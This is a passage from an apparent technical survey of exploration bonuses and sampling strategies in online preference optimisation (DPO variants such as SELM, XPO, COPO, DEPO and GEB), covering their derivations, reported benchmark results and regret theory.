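where $V^*$ is the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt. In the earlier Shrek example, with $\beta = 1$, this gives 0.94 whichever of the three answers one puts in. Now take a policy that gives "Ogre." only 10% of the time instead of the optimal 23.5%. The same formula applied to "Ogre." gives $0 - \log(0.1/0.6) = 1.79$. The policy acts as though much better answers were available than the data support. Lowering the log-probability of the original model's answers is thus a way of making the policy optimistic without estimating any uncertainty.

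*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same quantity. It looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and whose best achievable value is high. Adding a constant to the reward would inflate that value, so VPO considers only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed "calibration policy" $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Substituting the implicit reward then gives the term above with $\mu = \pi_{\text{cal}}$ and $c = \alpha\beta$. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the result is SELM's loss. For offline training, where no judge will check untested responses, VPO reverses the term's sign, which pulls the policy towards the calibration policy.

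### Counting what has already been tried

None of these three terms records which responses the oracle has judged. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, build such a record into their method, COPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

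Here $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the response has appeared in past data, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The loss falls when the policy moves probability towards responses with low counts.

Suppose the data contain "Ogre." 99 times, the plain "Yes" 24 times and the reply in character never. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonuses are 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The starting policy gives these answers 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, so its average bonus is 0.18. The gradient of the average bonus with respect to each answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its bonus and the average, which gives −0.048, +0.007 and +0.041. SELM's term has no effect at this point, but the count bonus raises the logit of the untested reply the most.

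However, the push is proportional to the answer's current probability. If the reply in character had a probability of one in a million, the push on it would also be smaller than one in a million. A count bonus can speed up the rise in probability of answers that the model occasionally gives, but it has little effect on answers that the model almost never gives.

Exact counts are also useless for long text, since a model rarely writes the same response twice. COPO replaces them with pseudo-counts from a coin-flipping network, a small neural network that works as follows:

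1. Each time a response occurs in the data, it gets a fresh label: a list of $d$ random numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance.
2. The network learns to predict the label from the response by minimising the squared error. For a response that occurs $m$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $m$ labels.
3. The +1s and −1s in that average partly cancel. Each number in it has an expected square of $1/m$, so the mean square of the network's output estimates $1/m$, and its square root gives the bonus $1/\sqrt{m}$.

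A response seen once keeps its label of ±1s and gets a bonus of 1, while one seen four times gets about 0.5. The network has two hidden layers of 32 and 20 units. Its input is the last hidden state of a frozen language model that has read the prompt and response, so differently worded replies with similar hidden states share a count, and how new a response looks depends on what those hidden states represent.

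### A radius of uncertainty

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure coverage for pairs instead of single responses. Their method, DEPO, describes each response by 512 numbers computed from a frozen model's hidden states. The difference between two responses' descriptions is a vector $\psi$, and the uncertainty about which response is better is

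$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

where the sum covers past comparisons and $\gamma$ sets the scale. If $n$ earlier comparisons had exactly the same $\psi$, of length one, and $\lambda = 1$, then $b = \gamma/\sqrt{n+1}$. The formula thus behaves like a count, but comparisons that differ in similar ways contribute to one another's counts.

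In the theoretical version, the bonus is the average of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y') + b)$, where $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from a second policy called the sampler. This is an optimistic estimate of how often the policy's answer would win. Computing it exactly requires new samples throughout training, so the practical loss reuses stored ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DEPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \sum_s \sigma\big(\hat r(x_s,y'_s) + b_s\big).$$

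The term for the sampler's response has a minus sign in the theoretical bonus but a plus sign in the practical loss. As printed, the practical loss rewards the policy for making already sampled responses more likely. This may be a misprint, since Li and colleagues show a minus sign in the similar bonus of an earlier method, POPO.

Correcting the sign would leave another problem. For stored pairs, $b_s$ is a fixed number that the policy cannot change, so it affects training only through the slope of $\sigma$. That slope is steepest at zero, so when a response's implicit reward is near zero, more uncertainty produces a smaller gradient. The effect is also tiny, because the published settings keep a typical $b_s$ at about 0.02, which changes the slope from 0.25 to 0.249975. If the experiments followed the printed loss, the uncertainty estimate can hardly explain DEPO's results.

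### What each method reports for itself

All four papers compare their method with iterative DPO over three rounds. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores were as follows.

| Method | Starting model | Iterative DPO, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | With the bonus, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 23.27 / 23.68 / 27.33 | 22.14 / 24.65 / 29.35 |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 20.53 / 22.12 / 22.19 | 22.53 / 21.84 / 22.15 |
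| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 20.53 / 22.12 / 22.19 | 26.43 / 27.21 / 26.91 |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.89 / 33.91 / 33.17 | 33.68 / 34.30 / 35.54 |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | – / – / 36.14 | – / – / 41.56 |

XPO's scores follow the pattern that exploration should produce. XPO is slightly behind in the first round, when both methods train on answers from the same starting model, then pulls ahead as its own answers enter the data. It finishes ahead on Arena-Hard, by 27.2 to 24.9, and on GSM8K math problems, by 76.0% to 72.9%. But Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can differ by three to four points on the chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's lead.

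VPO and COPO show a different pattern. VPO leads DPO by two points after the first round and by nothing after the third. COPO on Zephyr is already 5.9 points ahead after the first round and gains almost nothing afterwards. During the first round, the bonus cannot have changed which answers the judge saw, so the early lead cannot come from better coverage of the response space, which is how Bai and colleagues explain their results. The bonus may improve the final model directly, or the training runs may differ in some other respect. The second explanation is plausible because neither comparison seems to use newly trained baselines. Cen and colleagues took their DPO scores from the SELM paper, and the DPO scores that Bai and colleagues report match that paper to the second decimal place.

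Exploration bonuses may lengthen answers as a side effect. In COPO's last round on Zephyr, the average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters. The raw win rate rose from 22.6% to 23.6%, while the length-controlled win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages longer answers because length alone can make an answer look new.

A separate experiment by Cen and colleagues is more favourable to VPO. A small PaLM 2 model learned to summarise Reddit posts, writing new responses throughout training instead of in three large batches. VPO beat online DPO in direct comparisons and did better with a larger bonus, although its win rate fluctuated more during training.

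DEPO has the largest lead over DPO on a Llama model, with a reported error of about 0.6 points on each score. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also ran XPO, which scored 38.23. Xie and colleagues had earlier got 29.35 with XPO from the same starting model, but with different prompts and a different judge during training. That difference of about nine points is larger than any gain from a bonus in the table.

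The two papers also differ on where the second response should come from. Xie and colleagues argue that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when $\beta$ is small. With DEPO, drawing both from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, against 91.7% when one response came from the previous policy and the other from the original model. The expected harm did not appear in this experiment, but one experiment does not refute the argument, which concerns what can happen in bad cases.

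### A bonus that cancels out

Li and colleagues ask what a bonus must do to count as exploration, and answer with an optimism condition. Let $B$ be the bonus to be maximised, and let $\pi_s$ be the mixture of all the policies that have produced data so far. The condition is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y\mid x)}\right) < 0.$$

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus raises the probability of a response. The condition requires this effect to be stronger for responses that past policies generated less often. Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ exactly, so Li and colleagues use the reference policy in its place.

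They then examine the bonus in the form that they attribute to SELM and VPO, the best achievable value

$$B(r) = \max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They prove in a lemma that a reward model trained with this bonus leads to the same set of optimal policies as one trained without it. The proof uses the implicit reward, which makes the logarithm zero, as in SELM's derivation, and leaves only the ordinary DPO loss.

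Intuitively, the two optimisations work against each other. The outer one raises the reward wherever the policy puts its probability. The inner one chooses that policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the chosen policy puts much of its probability where the reference does. The bonus therefore tends to inflate rewards for familiar responses. Under the usual penalty, reverse KL, the whole effect cancels to a constant.

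Other penalties can give worse results. With forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, the same construction gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$. This is highest when the policy equals the reference, so maximising it pulls the policy back towards the reference. It is SELM's term with the opposite sign. Li and colleagues tested such bonuses on two models with two penalties, forward KL and the Hellinger distance. In three of the four cases, the win rate against the untrained model was lower than without a bonus.

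### How far the objection reaches

The lemma depends on how one sets the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ implicitly sets this constant for each reward function so that the best achievable value is zero. No reward function can then look more promising than another.

SELM and VPO choose the constant so that each reward averages zero over the reference policy's answers. SELM does this by subtracting the reference policy's average reward, and VPO by its calibration condition. The two Shrek policies from the previous section give the reply in character 90% and 1% of the time. With the lemma's constant, the reward functions behind them both have a value of zero. With the constant used in SELM and VPO, their values equal the divergences given in that section, 2.11 and 0.16, so the bonus is larger for the first.

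Li and colleagues accept this for SELM, and they also class the terms that XPO and VPO end up implementing as valid special cases of their own framework. Their remaining objection is that the derivations work only for reverse KL. This limits anyone who wants a different penalty, but it does not show that the published methods fail to explore.

They also criticise VPO for using rejected responses to stand in for the calibration policy, since the average reward of those responses need not be zero. This point is weaker than it sounds, because subtracting a constant from the reward can make its average zero under any distribution without affecting comparisons. However, the rejected responses break another of Cen and colleagues' assumptions, that the calibration policy is fixed independently of the algorithm.

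Passing the optimism condition doesn't guarantee exploration either. SELM's term passes because its inner derivative, $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, becomes more negative as the reference probability rises. But this derivative treats each response's probability as if it could change alone. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the term can make a rare response even rarer, as the previous section showed.

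### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues' repair, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), replaces the reward inside the value formula with one that also depends on the reference policy, to offset the pull of the penalty. Under reverse KL, the result is simple. Apart from constants, the bonus is

$$B = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(x,y)\big],$$

where $u$ can be any function that falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises and stays above one. SELM's term corresponds to $u = 1 - \log\pi$. Choosing $u = 2 - \pi$ gives one of the new bonuses, $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi(y\mid x)]$, which penalises the policy for agreeing with the reference about which responses are likely.

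In the Shrek example, unlike SELM's term, this bonus moves probability away from the most common answer starting with the first update, when the policy and the reference are still identical. The net pushes on the logits are −0.069 for "Ogre.", +0.047 for the plain "Yes" and +0.022 for the reply in character.

Whole responses have tiny probabilities, and the gradient of this bonus shrinks in proportion. The longer Shrek answer in the first section, for example, had a log-probability of −38, which is a probability of about $3\times10^{-17}$. Taken literally, the bonus would have no noticeable effect on ordinary chat responses at any of the weights the researchers tried, from 1 down to $10^{-8}$. Either the experiments used a larger quantity, such as an average probability per token, or the gains came from something other than the stated bonus.

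The implementation also computes the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of the preferred ones. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that rejected responses lie in regions the reference model rarely visits. But in their training loop, both responses in a pair are sampled from the same model, and losing a comparison does not make a response rare. If rejected responses were rare, lowering their probability would discourage the exploration that the bonus is meant to encourage. An extra penalty on rejected responses could improve the model without any exploration, by strengthening the training signal from each comparison.

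### Whether the responses changed

A direct test is to look at what the trained models write. Li and colleagues plotted the reference policy's log-probability for responses sampled in the last round. Models trained with GEB produced more responses that are unlikely under the reference policy than models trained with DPO did. GEB is designed to cause this shift, but a model can also produce it by moving further from the reference in one direction, even if its own answers become more alike.

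They therefore also measured diversity with distinct-$n$, the number of different $n$-word sequences in a body of text divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences.

| Training | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0189 | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 |
| GEB, $u = 2-\pi$ | 0.0192 | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 |
| GEB, $u = 1/\pi$ | 0.0191 | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 |
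| GEB, $u = \operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)+1$ | 0.0192 | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 |

The scores barely change. The largest increase in any column is under 2%, and the first GEB variant is less diverse than DPO on two of the four measures. Distinct-$n$ over a whole collection is also a crude measure, because answers to different prompts use different words anyway. It is weak evidence of whether the model gives several different answers to the same prompt, which would make a comparison informative. GPT-4 rated GEB's responses about as coherent as DPO's, so the bonus did not make the model write nonsense.

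Zhang, Tang and colleagues report a larger change for DEPO, measured on the vectors $\psi$ of the collected pairs. The ten most important directions account for 59% of the variation with DEPO and 69% with DPO, which suggests that DEPO's comparisons differ in more varied ways. They also report an "effective dimension" of 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. These figures are incompatible under the paper's formulas, because if ten directions account for 69% of the variation, the effective dimension can be at most 21 out of 512, or about 4%. At least one of the two measures must be wrong or differ from its stated definition.

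### Prompts whose correct answers are rare

Exploration should help most when good answers exist but the model seldom writes them. Li and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 1,000 options, where the best option started with a low probability. The policy trained with DPO settled on a worse option because it never sampled the best one. All three GEB variants found the best option. Each option in this problem has a far higher probability than a long text does, so the bonus can work as designed.

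For their test with a language model, they started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B, the reference model, could solve within two attempts. A program checked the answers to the remaining 12,000, and each training pair consisted of one correct and one wrong response. They measured Pass@16, the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

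| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB, $u = 2-\pi$ | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, $u = 1/\pi$ | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh version | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

The average gain of five to six points is much larger than the changes in distinct-$n$. Pass@16 suits the question because it rewards a model for trying different approaches to the same problem. All three variants improve on DPO on every test set. The AIME gain alone would mean little, since it amounts to fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems, but the gains on OlympiadBench are seven to eight points.

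The comparison does not include SELM or XPO, so we can't tell from it whether GEB's new formulas improve on the older bonuses. Correct answers in this experiment were also rare but not absent, because every training pair needed one. A program that recognises correct answers is also a far more reliable oracle than a judge of open-ended writing, where an unusual response may score well only because the judge misreads it.

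## What theory says about the need for exploration

The benchmark gains from exploration bonuses are small enough that noise could account for many of them. Instead of running benchmarks, theorists define a simplified learning problem and calculate how many comparisons a method needs to solve it. Some of their results seem to show that passive exploration fails badly, and others that it does about as well as any method could. These results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed.

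### Regret and sample complexity

Let $J(\pi)$ be the penalised reward from the RLHF objective, averaged over prompts, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big],$$

which is the total reward lost by using the learner's successive policies $\pi_t$ instead of the best one. A learner that never improves loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

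Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a method needs to find a policy within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Regret of $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons means an average loss of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so getting within 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons. Regret of $\log T$ means an average loss of $(\log T)/T$, so about 650 comparisons are enough. The bounds in actual theorems multiply these rates by other factors, which often matter more in this setting.

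### An answer that passive sampling misses

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two responses, whose rewards are 1 and ½. The reference policy produces the better response with probability $p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is tiny when $\beta$ is small.

If online DPO draws the worse response twice, the pair compares that response with itself, the DPO loss is $\log 2$ for every policy, and the learner can stay at the reference. There is roughly a 37% chance that the better response never appears in the first $1/(2p)$ rounds. So for any number of rounds up to

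$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)},$$

there is a substantial chance that every policy so far falls short of the best by at least 1/8. The result holds for $\beta$ below about 0.087. At $\beta = 0.05$ the formula gives only 6 comparisons, but at 0.01, the value in SELM's published settings, it gives about 134,000, and at 0.005 it gives 36 billion.

The waiting time of $1/(2p)$ is the same as in the earlier Shrek example, and $\beta$ matters here only because the reference policy in this problem gives the better response less often as $\beta$ falls. Moving all the probability to that response incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/p)$, which is 1/8 for every $\beta$, and gains almost half a point of reward. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the best policy to rely on a response that the reference almost never gives. If the reference gave the better response 5% of the time regardless of $\beta$, lowering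 $\beta$ would not make that response harder to find.

Offline and iterative DPO fail on the same problem. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the known weakness of stale data, because the learner makes no progress even when every response is newly generated.

### What optimism guarantees

XPO's guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with a quantity called coverability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

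For a single prompt, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if some distribution $\mu$ gives a reasonable probability to every response that any candidate policy is likely to produce. The learner does not need to know $\mu$. In the two-response problem, a $\mu$ that splits its probability equally makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ at most 2. If the reference policy is used in place of $\mu$, the ratio can reach $1/p$, or about 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

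Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the best of XPO's policies falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true rewards, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The bound contains no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

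In the two-response problem, Xie and colleagues allow only two candidate policies, the reference and the optimum. If every pair so far consists of two copies of the worse response, both policies have the same DPO loss. XPO's bonus penalises the probability of the worse response, which is the reference's usual answer, and so breaks the tie in favour of the optimum. The learner then needs only one uninformative comparison before it tries the better response.

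Nobody knows how large $C_{\text{cov}}$ is for a real language model. The only general upper bound is the number of possible responses, which is $10^{500}$ for 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues point out that $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be far smaller if the candidate policies resemble one another.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for SELM, using a proof technique they credit to Xie and colleagues. Their regret bound includes the factor $\exp(2R_{\max})$ and grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. They note that the algorithm they analyse differs from the one they ran and is closer to XPO. The theorem therefore does not cover the three-round procedure that produced SELM's benchmark scores.

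It also makes a surprisingly strong assumption. Zhang and colleagues require $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ to be at most $R_{\max}$ for every candidate policy, whereas XPO's theorem allows it to reach $V_{\max}/\beta$. With $R_{\max} = 3$, no candidate could give a response more than about 20 times as often as the reference does. This excludes the very rare answers that make exploration necessary. They may have omitted a factor of $\beta$, since they describe the bounded quantity as DPO's implicit reward, which includes $\beta$.

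### Why greedy sampling can be enough

The case against exploration bonuses comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. "Greedy" here means that the learner trusts its current reward estimate and adds no bonus for uncertainty. It still samples its responses at random. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
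2. Ask the oracle which is better.
3. Find the reward function that best fits all the comparisons so far.
4. Make the next policy the exact optimum for that reward function under the KL penalty.

With true rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1/\beta$, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\; d\; \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $d$ measures how often a new comparison can differ substantially from all the earlier ones. For fixed $\eta$ and a $d$ that grows slowly with $T$, regret grows only logarithmically. Optimistic methods had already achieved this rate under the Bradley-Terry model, but they needed confidence bounds that are expensive to compute. Wu and colleagues also prove it for general preferences, which may be circular.

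The proof relies on the KL penalty in two ways. One is that the penalty keeps every possible optimum close to the reference. In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor $e^{\eta r}$ and the normalising constant both lie between 1 and $e^{\eta}$. So for every response,

$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}.$$

A response that the best policy gives often cannot be arbitrarily rare under the reference, and ordinary sampling will eventually test it.

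The penalty also limits the loss from small errors in the estimated reward. An error adds at most $\eta$ times its mean square to the loss. Squared errors shrink roughly as $1/t$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$ grows as $\log T$. Without the penalty, a learner switches abruptly to whichever response looks best, so its loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and adds up to about $\sqrt{T}$.

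The hidden factor is $e^{\eta}$. It is 2.7 for $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\eta = 10$, which corresponds to the common DPO setting of $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\beta$ | $\eta = 1/\beta$ | Rounds for which passive sampling can fail, $\tfrac12 e^{\eta/8}$ | Factor in the greedy regret bound, $e^{\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Result does not apply | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Result does not apply | 22,026 |
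| 0.05 | 20 | 6 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 134,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

The two results are compatible because Xie and colleagues study how long a learner can remain stuck as $\beta$ shrinks, while Wu and colleagues study how regret grows once $T$ is large, with $\beta$ fixed. In the two-response problem, the better response has probability $e^{-\eta/8}$ under the reference. Even a policy that always chose it would raise its probability by a factor of only $e^{\eta/8}$, well within the ratio of $e^{\eta}$ that the greedy analysis allows. The greedy learner could also stay at the reference for $\tfrac12 e^{\eta/8}$ rounds, losing at least 1/8 in each, without violating its regret bound.

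A logarithmic rate is therefore of little practical use when $\beta$ is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, each round loses at most two points of penalised reward, so regret never exceeds $2T$ under any method. At $\eta = 10$, the greedy bound improves on this limit only after tens of thousands of rounds, and at $\eta = 100$ it never does so in practice. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor $e^{\eta}$ is necessary. The two-response problem suggests that greedy sampling cannot avoid some exponential factor, though the exponent might be smaller than $\eta$.

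Their simulations cover only the easy end of this range, with six possible responses and $\eta = 1$, where the hidden factor is just 2.7. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as optimism, with slightly higher regret. This supports the theorem but is weak evidence about a language model at $\beta = 0.01$, which may almost never write its best answer.

### When a comparison carries almost no information

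Optimism removes the explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but the bounds for XPO and SELM still grow exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues call this an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a different algorithm can avoid this growth.

The problem comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid curve. Suppose a weak response has a reward of 0 and two strong ones have rewards of 6 and 8. The strong ones beat the weak one 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, and it would take thousands of comparisons to detect that difference. But when the strong responses are compared with each other, the one with a reward of 8 wins 88% of the time, so a few comparisons are usually enough to tell which is better.

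If the current policy's responses are always compared with the original model's, as in XPO's theoretical version, a policy that has become much better wins nearly every comparison, and the results give little information about how to improve it further. Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids this problem but carries the risk that Xie and colleagues warned about.

Chen and colleagues use an opponent that changes only occasionally. Their method, SE-POPO, works as follows:

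1. Start with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. Train a policy on comparisons between its own responses and the opponent's, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against that opponent.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and train again from the reference.
4. Repeat for about $R_{\max}$ stages.

A win rate cannot exceed 1, however large the rewards, so the learner can estimate it without exponentially many samples. If the opponent is far below the best policy, a new policy that nearly matches the best policy's win rate against that opponent must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After enough stages, the opponent is strong enough for win rates to reflect differences in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate.

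The number of comparisons then grows with $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$. XPO's bound implies growth with $e^{4R_{\max}}/\varepsilon^2$, since halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

| Reward range | Win rate of best against worst | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | $R_{\max}^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 163,000 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 99.3% | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ | 78,125 |
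| 10 | 99.995% | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{7}$ |

The bounds have different constants, so these columns can be used to compare growth but not to predict label counts. The main theorem for SE-POPO also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. It assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of known features, although an appendix extends the result to more general models. The penalty for rare answers comes from the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the reference policy. If the optimal policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, the divergence is about 14, which is a much smaller penalty than a factor of a million.

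Chen and colleagues simplified the method for their experiments because drawing new responses to compute the full bonus was too slow. Their version drops the policy's own response from the bonus and only discourages the opponent's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when $\beta$ is small enough.

They also tested the explanation about weak opponents with ordinary iterative DPO. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate over the starting model rose from 86.95% in the second round to 91.24% in the third. When one response came from the starting model, it rose from 86.83% to 89.44%. The direction fits the theory, but the third-round difference is under two points. The paper's table of average rewards shows the opposite ordering in the third round, but two entries are probably swapped, since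 the larger value matches the ordinary DPO result elsewhere in the paper.

### Learning only which answer is best

Regret for the whole policy may be a stricter test than some uses require. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response that the learned reward function ranks highest. "Temperature-zero regret" is the true reward lost by choosing that response instead of the best one. The name refers to the sampling temperature, which removes randomness when set to zero.

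Under this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays bounded no matter how long training continues. The proof assumes that the best response to each prompt scores higher than all others by a fixed margin. Any reward function that ranks a wrong response first must then fit the preferences worse than the true one by at least a fixed amount. The probability that this difference doesn't show up in the data falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. For offline training on responses from the reference policy, Kang proves that the expected loss falls exponentially with the amount of data.

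A bounded quantity can still be large. If rewards, measured from the reference policy's average, lie between −1 and 1, the online bound includes a factor of $e^{8\eta}$, which is about 3,000 at $\eta = 1$ and $5.5 \times 10^{34}$ at $\eta = 10$. The offline bound has no such factor, but how fast it improves still depends on how often the reference policy produces informative comparisons. If the best response almost never appears, the bound can improve extremely slowly.

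Kang's simulations again use six responses, with $\eta$ between 1 and 3. The learned reward function nearly always picked the best response well before 100 comparisons. However, Kang searched for a problem with a clear winner and selected one where the best response led by at least 0.27 in every context. The reference policy also gave each response one time in six, so no response was rare.

Temperature-zero regret suits a system that generates many candidates and uses a reward model to choose among them. It is less informative for a chatbot that samples one answer. In the Shrek example with $\beta = 1$, this regret is zero as soon as the reward function ranks the in-character reply first, even though the optimal policy writes a different answer 61% of the time. Even a system that chooses among candidates can pick the best answer only if the policy has generated it.

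### Where real training departs from the theorems

The guarantees all assume realisability, meaning that one of the candidate models is exactly right. For most of these theorems, that requires a true reward function that explains the judge's preferences, and no such function exists for people with circular preferences. Deterministic oracles cause a different problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one response can beat another every time only if the gap in reward is infinite, which makes $R_{\max}$ infinite and even SE-POPO's polynomial bound vacuous. The general-preference theorem by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it works directly with win probabilities.

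A fixed margin is also implausible for open-ended requests. Two travel blogs that differ by one comma may be equally good, and a language model gives both some probability. Kang interprets the margin as a separation between responses that users can reliably tell apart. But the theorem requires the margin for every response the reference policy can produce, and under every candidate reward function. The simulations violate the second requirement, as Kang acknowledges, because one candidate reward function gives all responses the same reward.

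The published experiments on XPO do not test its lower bound either. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, just outside the range where their result on passive sampling applies. They also drew both responses from the current policy, although they warn against this on theoretical grounds, and reduced the bonus weight to zero in the third round. XPO's small benchmark lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence about the exponential gap in the theory.

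Exact optimisation may be the most important assumption. The theorems assume the learner can jump straight to the candidate with the lowest loss, while real training takes a limited number of small gradient steps. In the two-response problem, XPO's bonus immediately gives the better candidate the lowest loss. But if the policy starts at the reference and has one adjustable logit per response, each update initially moves each logit by only the product of $p$, the bonus's weight and the step size. At $\beta = 0.01$, $p$ is about $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Even if the weight times the step size were 1, far larger than in the published settings, gradient descent would need roughly 134,000 updates to make the better response common. Those updates would use computation rather than labels, but SELM's published runs made only about 80 to 160 updates per round.

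## Choosing which two responses to compare

The model generates a batch of candidate responses to one prompt, and an acquisition rule picks two to send to the oracle. This affects comparisons immediately, whereas an exploration bonus does so only after changing the policy's weights. Generating extra candidates takes more computation but no more labels. Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs, so the rule needs an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from each pair.

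### Uncertainty from an ensemble

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that one response beats another because the two are equally good, or because the model was trained on too few similar comparisons. A single predicted score doesn't distinguish these cases, and more labels would remove only the uncertainty that comes from too little data, called epistemic uncertainty.

The usual way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random points. The models' predictions converge where the labels provide enough information, but elsewhere they keep some of their initial differences. The spread of the predictions is therefore used as the measure of uncertainty.

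Training many full-sized reward models would take a lot of compute, so most methods share one large network that summarises the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each reward model then needs only its own small "head", a network with two hidden layers that turns the embedding into a score. In the recent Google DeepMind system by Asghari and colleagues, a hundred such heads and their supporting parts add well under 5% to a nine-billion-parameter model.

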